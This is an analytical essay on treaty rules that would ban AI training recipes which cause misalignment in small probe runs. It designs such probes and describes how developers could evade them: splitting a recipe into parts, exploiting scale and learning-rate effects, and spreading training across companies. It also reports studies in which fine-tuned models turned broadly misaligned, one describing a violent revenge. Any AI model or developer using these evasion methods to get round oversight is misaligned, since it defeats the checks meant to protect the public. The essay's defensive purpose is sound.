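# How AI training recipes could pass small-scale probe tests and keep their effect at scale, and how to prevent it

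## How a small test run can define a banned training method

Developers train a large language model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits a body of text or earns a high score on some task. How the model behaves afterwards depends on the training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls: the starting model, the data, the objective, the settings, and the order and length of the stages. Some recipes produce misaligned models, which deceive, seek power or encourage harm although nobody asked them to. A well-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave broadly.

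Researchers have proposed international agreements to halt the development of more powerful AI until people can do it safely. Such an agreement may need to ban particular training methods, and one way to define them is with a test. An inspecting body would apply a method to a small model under standard conditions, and the agreement would ban the method if the model became misaligned. No known treaty or published draft contains such a clause, but research groups already run this kind of experiment by training models with and without a suspect dataset and measuring the difference.

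### The rule step by step

A developer submits a new recipe to the verifier, the body that runs the tests and decides whether the recipe passes. The recipe may have several separable parts, called components, such as a dataset, a reward or a training stage. The verifier applies the recipe to a reference model, a starting model specified in advance in the rules, in a small training run called the probe run, which serves only to show what the recipe does. It also does a control run, which is the same run without the recipe. The verifier then asks both trained models the same questions, scores their answers for misalignment and calculates the difference between the scores. It repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds, which change incidental details of training such as the order of the examples, and averages the results.

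That average difference is the recipe's effect. The pass mark is the largest effect a recipe can have and still pass. A recipe whose effect exceeds the pass mark is a tainted method, which the agreement prohibits. The probe protocol fixes the model, its scale, the settings, the number of runs, the measurements and the pass mark in advance.

The control run matters because almost any further training changes a model a little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that even benign fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) raised harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. A verifier who looked only at the model after training would blame the recipe for that increase.

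Their own experiment is an example of a matched comparison. They trained each of 12 openly available models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with 5,400 examples per run. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began with a betrayal by a trusted person. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Across the whole test, the two versions' scores differed by 3.06 points with one random seed and 4.42 with another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences were 0.99 and 2.06, and only the larger was statistically significant, so a verifier with a single pair of runs could have reached either verdict on that model.

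König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the general formula for an effect of this kind:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

In a probe, y is the misalignment score, a is the recipe under test and ∅ is its absence. E is the expected value, or the average over all the random variation between runs. The symbol ψ is the set-up to which the verifier adds the recipe: the model, its size and the remaining settings. The effect τ is the expected misalignment with the recipe minus the expected misalignment without it. The verifier can only estimate τ, using as many runs as its resources allow.

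The formula defines each effect for a particular ψ. It doesn't require a recipe's effect on an 8-billion-parameter reference model to match its effect on a model eighty times larger, and the two may be quite different. A recipe could therefore pass the small test and still have the banned effect on the larger model.

### Evasion and the accidental pass

Suppose the pass mark is 5 points, where a point is one percentage point in the share of test answers that graders judge misaligned. A developer wants to use a recipe in a full run, the large training run for which the recipe is meant, on a model with 671 billion parameters. In that run 2% of the control model's answers would be misaligned, and 14% of the answers with the recipe. The effect is 12 points, more than twice the pass mark. (The figures are invented. Only the model's size comes from the DeepSeek experiment, whose ten-point scale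 measures something different.)

The rule ought to stop this recipe, and it will do so if the probe also shows more than 5 points. If the probe shows 3, the verifier lets the recipe through. With m for the pass mark, the failure looks like this:

τ(a, y; ψ_probe) ≤ m < τ(a, y; ψ_full)

Evasion means producing this pattern on purpose, by designing a recipe that passes the probe but whose effect in the full run exceeds the pass mark. The same pattern can occur when an honest developer doesn't know that the recipe will behave differently at scale. The insecure-code experiment suggests that this could easily happen. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment on both seeds in only two of their 12 models, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. A verifier with an 8-billion-parameter reference model might well have passed insecure code as harmless.

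An accidental pass is as bad as a deliberate evasion for the people who later encounter the model, but the verifier still has two reasons to distinguish them. First, penalties may depend on intent. Second, a protocol with a low error rate on ordinary recipes can still be easy to evade. If the verifier tests a hundred ordinary recipes and 3 wrongly pass, 3% is a fair estimate of the risk from honest developers, but not of the risk from a developer who deliberately searches for a recipe like those 3.

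### Why define the ban by an outcome

An outcome test doesn't require a list of forbidden techniques, because the verifier trains a model with the recipe, whatever the developer calls it, and measures the result. If a clause instead prohibited a specific technique, such as training on insecure code, a developer could relabel the dataset or change it just enough to fall outside the description. The clause would also miss other training data that does the same damage. Schreiber and Goldstein list studies that produced emergent misalignment with medical, security and legal data, and one that produced it by fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), even without harmful content.

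Published proposals for a halt have taken a different approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for a halt, restricts research in Article VIII of its draft agreement. An early version appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents that version as an illustration and states that its writers are not policymakers. Its Article VIII restricts research by subject, covering better methods for making frontier models, decentralised training, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, the fabrication of AI chips and the design of faster ones.

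The later text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds a test of purpose. It restricts only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and leaves work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis alone. An international division sorts the restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. The division may revise these categories as conditions change. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors also check that the developer uses only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist.

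Article VIII therefore deals with renaming by relying on the judgement of officials, who can update the list. It does not cover misalignment as such. Its categories concern how capable AI becomes, how cheaply people can build it and how well others can check. A dataset that made models more deceitful without making them more capable would fall outside them.

The draft's limits on computing power would also miss such a dataset. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Monitoring starts at 10²² operations, and the draft prohibits post-training (the stages after a model's main training) above 10²³ and all training above 10²⁴. If each of the 5,400 code examples from the experiment above is a thousand tokens (word fragments) long, training a 671-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations,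 by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a four-hundredth of the monitoring threshold. The best reason for a separate rule about methods is that a short training stage can change how a large model behaves while staying well below the compute limits.

The two approaches could be combined by requiring a training method to pass a probe before it joins the whitelist. MIRI's later paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves room for this because it deliberately doesn't specify which research an agreement would forbid. It lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including whistleblowers and reviews of training code.

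*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), criticizes the proposal to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argues that a rule defined by this outcome cannot operate until the harm has happened, and that after an extinction no one would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to prohibit measurable precursors, as nuclear agreements do with their thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Her examples for AI include systematic deception and the ability to replicate autonomously.

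This objection largely doesn't apply to a probe rule, because the rule measures a precursor. The verifier tests a small model for misalignment before the full run begins, and a recipe that scores above 5 points is never used on the large model. The rule also has the form Hernandez asks for, a number that an inspector can check and that leaves little to argue about in court.

Her essay's second warning does apply to the probe rule. She expects companies' lawyers to map the grey areas of any ban and find a compliant way round it, much as multinationals avoid tax by staying inside the letter of the law while still getting most of what it was meant to deny them. A numerical pass mark gives them a definite target. Nuclear thresholds are harder to get around than a probe threshold would be, because a bomb needs the plutonium itself. Three points of misalignment in a small model are only a sign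 of what might happen in a large one, and a developer may be able to change the small model's result without changing how the large one behaves.

Precise rules can also target the wrong thing. A reader commenting on Hernandez's essay cites the American ban on "assault weapons", which he argues defined them largely by appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on a draft Californian report about frontier models that policymakers should ask how well each element of a definition tracks the risk and how well it resists circumvention. Misalignment in a probe run tracks the risk better than a technique's name does, but whether it resists circumvention depends on the probe's protocol.

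### Why the test is small, and what that assumes

The most direct protocol would measure the effect at full size, but the usual objection is cost. König and colleagues note that a frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of processors to train and that developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once. A verifier who wanted five pairs of runs would have to train ten such models to judge a single recipe. Computing power also limits repeat runs well below the frontier. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports training its deliberately misaligned models on five random seeds at 7 to 20 billion parameters, but on only one at 70 billion because the researchers lacked the computing power for more.

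Cost is a weaker reason to use small probes when the recipe is a short fine-tuning run. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model four times, using two kinds of code and two seeds. For such recipes, the stronger reason is safety. A full-size test of a tainted method creates the model that the agreement exists to prevent, and somebody must then guard or destroy it, whereas a small misaligned model is much less dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the system's use as well as its creation.

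Misalignment may also be easier to see in a small model. To look aligned in a test and act otherwise elsewhere, a model must recognise the test, work out which answers the graders want and give them consistently. A weak model should be worse at each of these than a strong one. This is plausible reasoning rather than a measured result, and the same weakness may also keep a small model from developing misalignment at all. König and colleagues make the general point that if an emergent behaviour appears only above some size, researchers cannot study it in smaller models.

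This approach therefore depends on the assumption that visible misalignment in a small model is evidence about what the method does to a large one. König and colleagues state the strict version as an equation, in which the effect in the cheap set-up equals the effect in the set-up that matters. A weaker version is enough for a verifier. In the running example, the probe need not show 12 points; 6 would be enough, because any result above 5 stops the recipe. But the verifier cannot confirm the assumption without at least some experiments at larger scale.

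Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that susceptibility rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship with size. Its least susceptible models included Gemma 4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters. All three are far below the 200 billion parameters above which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects, so the two results may be compatible. Neither result gives a verifier a simple way to adjust small-run measurements for larger models, and the protocol's designers would need to consider how well small runs predict large ones.

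A developer can get the 12-point recipe through a probe with a 5-point threshold in three ways. It can split the recipe into components that each pass their own probe and produce the prohibited effect only when the full run combines them. It can rely on an effect that needs conditions the probe lacks, such as a larger model, longer training, a different base model or other data. Or it can tune the recipe to a published protocol until the test shows 5 points or less, without reducing the effect in the full run.

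## Choosing the size, settings and number of probe runs

A probe will misjudge some recipes even if every developer is honest, and a dishonest developer can exploit those errors. The verifier therefore needs to know how well small runs predict large ones in ordinary use. The best evidence comes from a similar commercial problem, choosing training data. Developers who can afford only one full run compare candidate datasets on small models to predict which will produce the best full-size model. Three research groups have tested how reliable this is, measuring loss (a model's error in predicting text) and scores on standard benchmarks. None measured misalignment, so a verifier cannot assume a misalignment probe would have the same error rates.

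### How well small models predict larger ones

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by automatic selection methods. They trained a model with 760 million parameters on each set, along with smaller models of various sizes down to 40 million. They then measured every model's loss on six test sets to see whether the training data that worked best for the small models also worked best for the large one.

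Models with 57 million parameters mostly predicted the large models' results. On C4, a collection of web text, a straight-line fit to the small models' losses explained 99% of the variation among the large models (an R² of 0.99). The figure was between 89% and 99% on four of the other test sets, but only 65% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The 40-million-parameter models predicted poorly on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions for which the 57-million-parameter models had explained 97% of the variation. A modest cut in model size can therefore make predictions much worse on one test but not on others, so a verifier who has checked a probe at one size shouldn't assume that it works at a smaller one.

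The paper's proxies have about 13 and 19 times fewer parameters than the large model. The paper describes them as 175 and 370 times smaller, but these are ratios of training compute, which are roughly the square of the parameter ratios because each model was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size. A verifier who uses an 8-billion-parameter reference model to judge a recipe for a 671-billion-parameter model must extrapolate across an 84-fold difference in parameters, more than four times the widest gap in this experiment.

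A high correlation still doesn't tell a verifier how often a decision will be right. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly, using 1,050 models trained on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters. Scores from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. About 60 of the 300 predictions were therefore wrong, even though nobody had designed any of the datasets to mislead.

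Some errors come from random variation between runs, and others from crossovers, in which one recipe does worse in small models but improves faster with size and overtakes the other. A comparison at a single size cannot predict a crossover. A verifier could instead run probes at several sizes and extend the trend, but this is not yet a proven improvement. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing it, and none beat a comparison at one size for the same amount of compute. They tested fairly simple curves, so better methods may exist.

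What the verifier measures also matters. Small models are bad at programming, and their pass rates on two coding benchmarks were almost useless for predicting which training text would make a 1-billion-parameter model better at coding. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer, about 80% of their predictions were right. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. A misalignment probe's verifier could record the probability of some fixed misaligned answers as well as grading what the model writes, because training may make a harmful answer more likely in a small model long before the model gives one. Nobody in these studies tried this with misalignment.

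These experiments also tested which of two recipes is better, whereas the verifier has to decide whether an effect is larger than 5 points. Suppose three recipes have effects of 1, 3 and 6 points in the probe and 4, 12 and 24 points in the full run. The order is the same and the correlation is perfect, but the probe passes the recipe with a 12-point effect in the full run. If the verifier knew that effects always grow fourfold, it could set the probe's pass mark at 1.25 points to keep full-run effects below 5. It would have to learn that factor from larger models, and at 1.25 points random variation would cause many more false alarms.

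### Why small experiments cannot settle the matter alone

This is a problem of external validity, or whether an effect measured in one set-up also holds in another. Control and repeat runs on a small model cannot establish it, and König and colleagues conclude that only additional experiments at a larger scale can.

Two curves of effect against model size can match at every size tested and diverge at larger ones. If a recipe's effect is 1 point at 1 billion parameters, 2 points at 3 billion and 3 points at 8 billion, it might level off at 3 points or reach 12 at 671 billion. More runs at the three small sizes would measure those three effects more precisely but wouldn't rule out either outcome.

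Extrapolation sometimes works very well. König and colleagues cite the developers of DeepSeek LLM, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite several groups who found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. This is a problem for a verifier, because many of the recipes it must judge change the training data. König and colleagues add that loss is unusually predictable and that other outcomes often aren't. Misalignment is one of these other outcomes, and the two studies of emergent misalignment and model size report conflicting trends.

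The verifier can also go wrong by changing the recipe so that it takes less compute to test. If a developer plans to add a dataset to a model's main training, the quickest probe is to fine-tune a finished model on that dataset. König and colleagues argue that this substitution leads privacy researchers to overestimate how much private data a model leaks, because fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, whereas a model tends to forget examples that it saw once, early in its main training. A misalignment probe that made the same substitution would measure the effect of a different recipe, which could be larger or smaller than the effect of the planned one. The probe should apply each component at the same stage as the full run does, even if that means using a smaller model.

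A protocol therefore needs some larger runs to calibrate the small ones. The verifier could take a few recipes with known effects, such as insecure code and its secure counterpart, and run them on both the 8-billion-parameter reference model and a guarded model of perhaps 70 billion. It could then use the ratio of the effects at the two sizes to estimate how much margin the pass mark needs. That estimate would apply to ordinary recipes at 70 billion parameters, and extending it to 671 billion would still be an extrapolation.

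### How the learning rate can reverse a verdict

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, can also change a probe's result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a version of it with more of the repetitive documents removed. They used three random seeds and two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. The original DCLM gave better loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the more heavily filtered version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

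A simplified calculation for a single training step explains how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately:

Δℓ ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients of the training and test loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. The first term measures how much a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss. H describes how the test loss curves, and the second term uses it to correct for long steps, which can overshoot. The second term depends on η squared, so it is negligible at low learning rates but matters at higher ones.

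Whoever chooses the learning rate η for a probe run can determine which of two datasets looks better. In an invented example, dataset A reduces the loss by 10η − 40η² and dataset B by 8η − 10η². At η = 0.01, the reductions are 0.096 and 0.079, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, they are 0.6 and 0.7, so B looks better.

Wang and colleagues compared how 23 data recipes ranked on small models and on larger ones with up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each recipe, as a real developer would. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they reduced the small models' learning rate below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model. They recommend rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, 10 to 100 times lower than usual. At these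 low rates, changing the batch size (the number of examples per step) or the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks parameters toward zero) barely changed the ranking, and results varied less from run to run.

This remedy is useful for ranking recipes, but it could be dangerous with a fixed pass mark. If the misalignment score responds to training as the loss does in the formula, its change at low learning rates is proportional to η. A recipe with a 12-point effect at the normal rate would then show about 1.2 points at a tenth of that rate over the same number of steps, and would easily pass a 5-point mark. The real relation may be less regular, and emergent misalignment might disappear altogether at such low rates. The experiments also covered only main training in which the model sees each text once, not the short fine-tuning runs that produce emergent misalignment. A verifier could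 still use low-rate runs to check whether a recipe changes the reference model as much as a known tainted method does under the same settings, but it should apply the 5-point mark only to runs at normal rates.

At normal learning rates the verdict is sensitive to the settings, so the protocol has to specify who chooses them. The simplest option is to fix one learning rate for every recipe, which takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and gives developers no say. Wang and colleagues criticise this practice, including its use in *DataDecide*, because a rate that suits one dataset can be wrong for another. A fixed rate may show a small effect for a recipe that would do great harm at the rate its developer intends to use. It also makes it easier to tune a recipe to pass the probe, because the rate is known in advance and doesn't change.

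Alternatively, the developer could choose the settings, since they are part of the recipe and an honest developer knows best which ones it will use. But the verifier cannot copy them from the full run, because the best learning rate usually falls as models get larger. Someone has to adapt the settings from 671 billion parameters to 8 billion, and several answers will look reasonable. The two learning rates that reversed the DCLM result were both ordinary choices. The developer could pick whichever defensible value gives the smallest effect, and the verifier would have no grounds to object.

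A range of learning rates set by the verifier is better than either. The verifier uses a published rule to translate the developer's declared settings into a learning rate for the probe, then runs the probe at that rate, a lower one and a higher one. It compares the largest of the three average effects with the pass mark. A developer then gains little from arguing about the translation, provided that the range covers the rates the full run could plausibly use. This requires three times as many runs and produces more false alarms. If a harmless recipe has a 5% chance of exceeding the pass mark at each rate, it has a 14% chance of exceeding it at one or more of them, assuming independent errors. The verifier can bring this back to about 5% by running enough repeats to reduce the chance at each rate to 1.7%.

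### How many runs the verifier needs

Even at one size and one learning rate, results vary with the random seed. Magnusson and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across repeat runs. The number of repeats a verifier needs depends on whether a recipe affects every run by a similar amount or only some runs.

Averaging over several runs works well when the effect is similar in every run. Suppose a recipe passes if its measured effect is below 5 points, and the difference between one recipe run and its control run is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. A recipe with a true effect of 3 points in the probe should pass, but a single pair of runs will wrongly fail it 31% of the time. Averaging four pairs reduces this to 16%, and averaging 16 pairs reduces it to 2%. A recipe with a true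 effect of 7 points wrongly passes at the same rates. Extra runs reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the pass mark would reduce one and increase the other.

Averaging fails when a recipe has a large effect in a few runs and none in the rest. For example, a recipe might add 20 points of misalignment in one run out of five and do nothing in the others. Its average effect would be 4 points, so it would pass however many times the verifier repeated the probe. But the developer will do the full run only once, and if the same odds hold at that scale, the resulting model has a one in five chance of being 20 points more misaligned.

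The same training recipe can succeed with most seeds and fail with others. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model, 59 times with different seeds to detect false answers. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but 12 fell below 0.70 and several were close to guessing. The average was 0.88, a score that almost none of the runs had. Over 36 recipes and 2,124 runs, 27 recipes had an average above 0.70, but 15 of those fell below 0.70 in more than one run in ten. These are failures to learn a task, and misalignment may not vary so abruptly between seeds. Still, training on insecure code had a significant effect on Llama-3.1-70B with one seed and not with the other, so a verifier shouldn't rule out such variation.

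The protocol should therefore count the runs that exceed some limit as well as averaging across runs. If an effect appears in a share p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an effect that appears in 20% of runs, this probability is 49% with three runs, 89% with ten and 96% with 14. The studies above usually used three seeds, which would miss such an effect about half the time.

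More runs also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a harmless recipe has a 3% chance of exceeding the limit in any one run, because of an unlucky seed or a grader's mistake. If one bad run is enough to stop a recipe, a verifier that does 14 runs per recipe will wrongly stop more than a third of the harmless ones. The verifier can require two or three bad runs instead, but then it needs more runs to catch the harmful recipes.

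| Number of runs | Bad runs needed to stop the recipe | Chance of stopping a recipe that goes wrong in 20% of runs | Chance of stopping a harmless recipe (3% per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 49% | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 26% |
| 14 | 1 | 96% | 35% |
| 14 | 2 | 80% | 6% |
| 30 | 3 | 96% | 6% |

With 30 runs and a limit of three, the verifier catches as many harmful recipes as with 14 runs and a limit of one, and it stops about a sixth as many harmless ones. The 3% figure is invented. A verifier would have to measure the real one by running recipes it knows to be harmless, and the right number of runs depends heavily on the result.

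Choi and colleagues' rule is to approve a recipe only if the runs show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it fails no more often than a stated tolerance. After N runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the results is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 10%, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 54%, and it takes 22 to bring that limit below 10%. A 5% tolerance with a 5% chance of error requires at least 59 failure-free runs, and a 1% tolerance with a 1% chance of error requires at least 459.

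This rule can refuse acceptable recipes from honest developers. A recipe that fails in 1% of runs is well within a 10% tolerance, but it has a 20% chance of being refused after 22 runs because the rule allows no failures. With 59 runs the rule allows two failures, and the chance of refusal drops to 2%. A recipe that fails in 5% of runs is still refused 57% of the time with 59 runs, and it needs 128 runs for an 80% chance of approval. Under a halt agreement, developers should probably bear the burden of proof anyway, since a wrongly refused recipe can have another, larger test, while a misaligned large model may be impossible to take back. But if the verifier often refuses harmless work, governments will come under pressure to weaken the test or leave the agreement.

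The number of runs and the limits must be set before the first run. If a verifier keeps adding runs until a recipe passes, or lets a developer resubmit refused recipes without penalty, many bad recipes will eventually pass by luck. Choi and colleagues allow for planned second tests by dividing the accepted chance of error between the first and second tests. They also require that each run use a new seed and that every run be counted, including any the tester would prefer to discard. In a probe, the verifier should draw the seeds itself so that the developer cannot supply favourable ones.

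Whether a verifier has enough computing power for all this depends on the recipe. Choi and colleagues needed about 2.6 hours of processor time to fine-tune and test a 14-billion-parameter model 59 times, because each run used only a small dataset. The 1,050 models in *DataDecide*, each with at most 1 billion parameters, took about 820,000 processor-hours because each was trained from scratch. Dozens of repeats are realistic for short fine-tuning recipes but not for changes to a model's main training, where the verifier will have to accept fewer runs or much smaller models.

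Larger models and repeated runs also draw on the same compute budget. With the same training data, the compute for a fine-tuning run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 90 runs at 8 billion parameters use about as much as ten at 70 billion. Putting the whole budget into the larger model leaves too few runs to separate a rare effect from noise, while precise results from the small model alone may not hold at the larger size. A sensible division would be 30 runs at 8 billion and seven at 70 billion. If an effect appears in one out of five runs at 70 billion, seven runs have a 79% chance of showing it at least once, even if it never appears in the smaller model.

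## Deciding what must be tested together as one recipe

A probe measures the effect of whatever the developer submits, so a developer with the 12-point recipe has a reason to submit it in parts. We assume for now that every component has the same effect in the probe as in the full run, to separate this problem from errors of scale.

### How a harmful recipe divides into parts that pass

In the simplest case, the components' effects add up. For example, a recipe might have three components that each raise the share of misaligned answers by 4 percentage points. If the developer submits them separately, each passes because its effect is below the 5-point limit, but the full run uses all three and raises the share by 12 points.

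Repeating the probe doesn't help, because the verifier already measures each component correctly. Suppose again that the difference between one recipe run and its control run has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the verifier averages 30 pairs of runs, each 4-point component passes 91% of the time, and all three pass 77% of the time. Twelve components of 1 point each would almost always pass.

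The verifier could add up the measured effects, which would give about 12 points and stop the recipe. But the random errors would add up too. If a harmless recipe had 20 components, each tested separately with 30 pairs of runs, the total would exceed 5 points about 6% of the time. A single test of all 20 together would almost never show an effect that large.

Addition also fails when components interact. For two components, A and B:

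τ(A and B) = τ(A) + τ(B) + I(A, B)

The last term, I, is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects don't account for. When the effects simply add up, I is zero. The table compares the two cases, using invented figures.

| Components in the run | Misaligned answers when effects add up | Misaligned answers when components interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
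| A only | 6% | 2% |
| B only | 6% | 2% |
| Both | 10% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, A and B each have an effect of zero alone but an effect of 12 points together. Testing the components separately can't stop this recipe, however strict the pass mark, because neither has an effect to measure on its own. Researchers have shown that training components that look harmless separately can combine to produce a harmful model, so a verifier has to allow for this.

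Interactions can also reduce an effect. A dataset might have an 8-point effect alone but only a 2-point effect when safety training follows it. A verifier who tested only the dataset would then reject a recipe that is acceptable as a whole.

### Which combinations to test

If the verifier knows which components the full run will use, and in what order, it only needs to test that sequence. Combinations become a problem when the verifier approves components one at a time for later use, as with the whitelist that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve each monitored run and may demand changes, but the only check the draft prescribes is that the training code uses no unlisted techniques.

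A list of 20 components allows 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 combinations of all sizes. Order matters too, because later training can overwrite earlier training or build on it, and 20 components have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. At 30 runs per combination, testing the pairs would take 5,700 runs and testing every combination would take about 31 million, even with only one order for each.

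The alternative that needs the fewest runs is to test the whole recipe at once. This takes 30 recipe runs and 30 control runs, whether the recipe has two components or two hundred, and it catches both the additive and the interacting recipe. It misses harm that appears when someone departs from the recipe. Suppose 19 components together have an effect of 15 points, and the twentieth, a stage of safety training, reduces this to 3, so the recipe passes. If the developer then skips the safety training in the full run, or a customer's later training removes its effect, the total effect returns to 15 points.

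A leave-one-out test can reveal this dependence. The verifier repeats the probe 20 times, removing a different component each time, and finds that the effect rises from 3 to 15 points without the safety training. It then knows to look for that stage in the full run. An honest developer whose recipe has failed can use the same test to find the component responsible. But the test can mislead when two components have the same effect. If either of two datasets is enough to produce a 12-point effect, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

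Random combinations are better suited to a whitelist, because nobody knows yet which components developers will use together. In every run, the verifier includes each of the 20 components with a probability of one half and trains a model with the components drawn. In 60 runs, any given pair appears together about 15 times. If a pair has a joint effect of 12 points, those 15 runs will score about 12 points worse than the other 45, with a random error of less than one point. The verifier can check all 190 pairs for joint effects using the same 60 runs.

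This efficiency disappears for larger combinations. A particular set of five components appears together in about two of the 60 runs, and a particular set of ten will probably never appear. An effect that occurs with only some random seeds would also be hard to recognise, because each combination runs only once or twice.

| Test of 20 components | Training runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each component alone, 30 runs each | 630 | Effects that add up or need several components |
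| Whole recipe | 60 | Effects that appear if someone omits or adds a component |
| Whole recipe and leave-one-out | 660 | Components that can replace one another |
| 60 random combinations, one run each | 60 | Effects that need many components or appear with few seeds |
| Every pair, 30 runs each | 5,730 | Effects that need three or more components |

(The counts include 30 shared control runs, except for the random combinations, which the verifier compares with one another.)

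For a declared recipe, the verifier should therefore test the whole recipe first. This takes less than a tenth of the compute needed to test the components separately, and it is the only practical test that covers interactions among any number of them. The verifier can reserve leave-one-out tests, which take 30 runs per component, for components meant to correct or restrain the model. The verifier can also test random combinations to screen a whitelist for dangerous pairs, but a training run that uses whitelisted components still needs its own whole-recipe test.

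### Splitting a recipe across years and companies

A whole-recipe test needs a rule about where a recipe begins. Suppose one company trains a model with a recipe that makes it 4 points more misaligned than the control, gets the recipe cleared, and sells the model. A second company fine-tunes the model with another 4-point recipe, and a third does the same to the result. Each company has submitted everything it did, but the final model is 12 points more misaligned than the control. The companies may have planned this together, or none of them may have noticed. A single developer could also do it, one stage per year.

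Developers can merge two or more trained models without further training, for instance by averaging their parameters. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by learning or search, and plain averaging arguably falls outside that definition. Their compute limits also apply to each run, and the draft doesn't say that successive runs on one model count together. A developer could run a short fine-tuning stage like the insecure-code example more than 400 times on a 671-billion-parameter model before the total compute reached the monitoring threshold.

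A cumulative rule would close this gap by treating all training since the last cleared checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) as one recipe, whoever did it. If the second company fine-tunes a cleared model and sells it on without a test, the third company would have to submit both stages. For a merged model, the recipe would include the merging and the training of every model that went into it.

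No known agreement contains such a rule. The verifier has to keep measuring from the original starting point, because if each clearance resets the count to zero, the three companies can still pass with 4 points each. The verifier could do this by saving the small models from each cleared probe, applying the next stage to them, and comparing the results with the original control runs. The first company's test would show 4 points, and the second company's would show 8 and fail.

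This method also catches interactions between stages, because the small models have gone through the same sequence as the large one. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the earlier training. Storage is not an obstacle, since thirty 8-billion-parameter models take up about 480 gigabytes in total at the usual two bytes per parameter.

The effect already measured in a model counts toward the buyer's pass mark, so whoever buys a model cleared at 4 points can add only 1 more. The people who later encounter the model are affected by its total misalignment, whichever company caused it, though this rule may seem unfair to the buyer. Publishing the measured effect with each clearance would let buyers take it into account before they pay.

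The rule is hard to apply mainly because the verifier has to know a model's ancestry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of ways to monitor AI chips, reports that people can strip or forge the provenance records of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training and is too widespread for regulators to track. Ansari also notes that when developers combine systems or keep refining a prototype, the line between one model and the next becomes unclear.

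Even a full record of changes to a model's parameters can leave out an ancestor if the model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's output. Ansari cites an analysis of compute thresholds that describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model, never deploys it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. The teacher's parameters appear nowhere in the product. A declaration of ancestry therefore has to name the models that generated the training data as well as the starting model.

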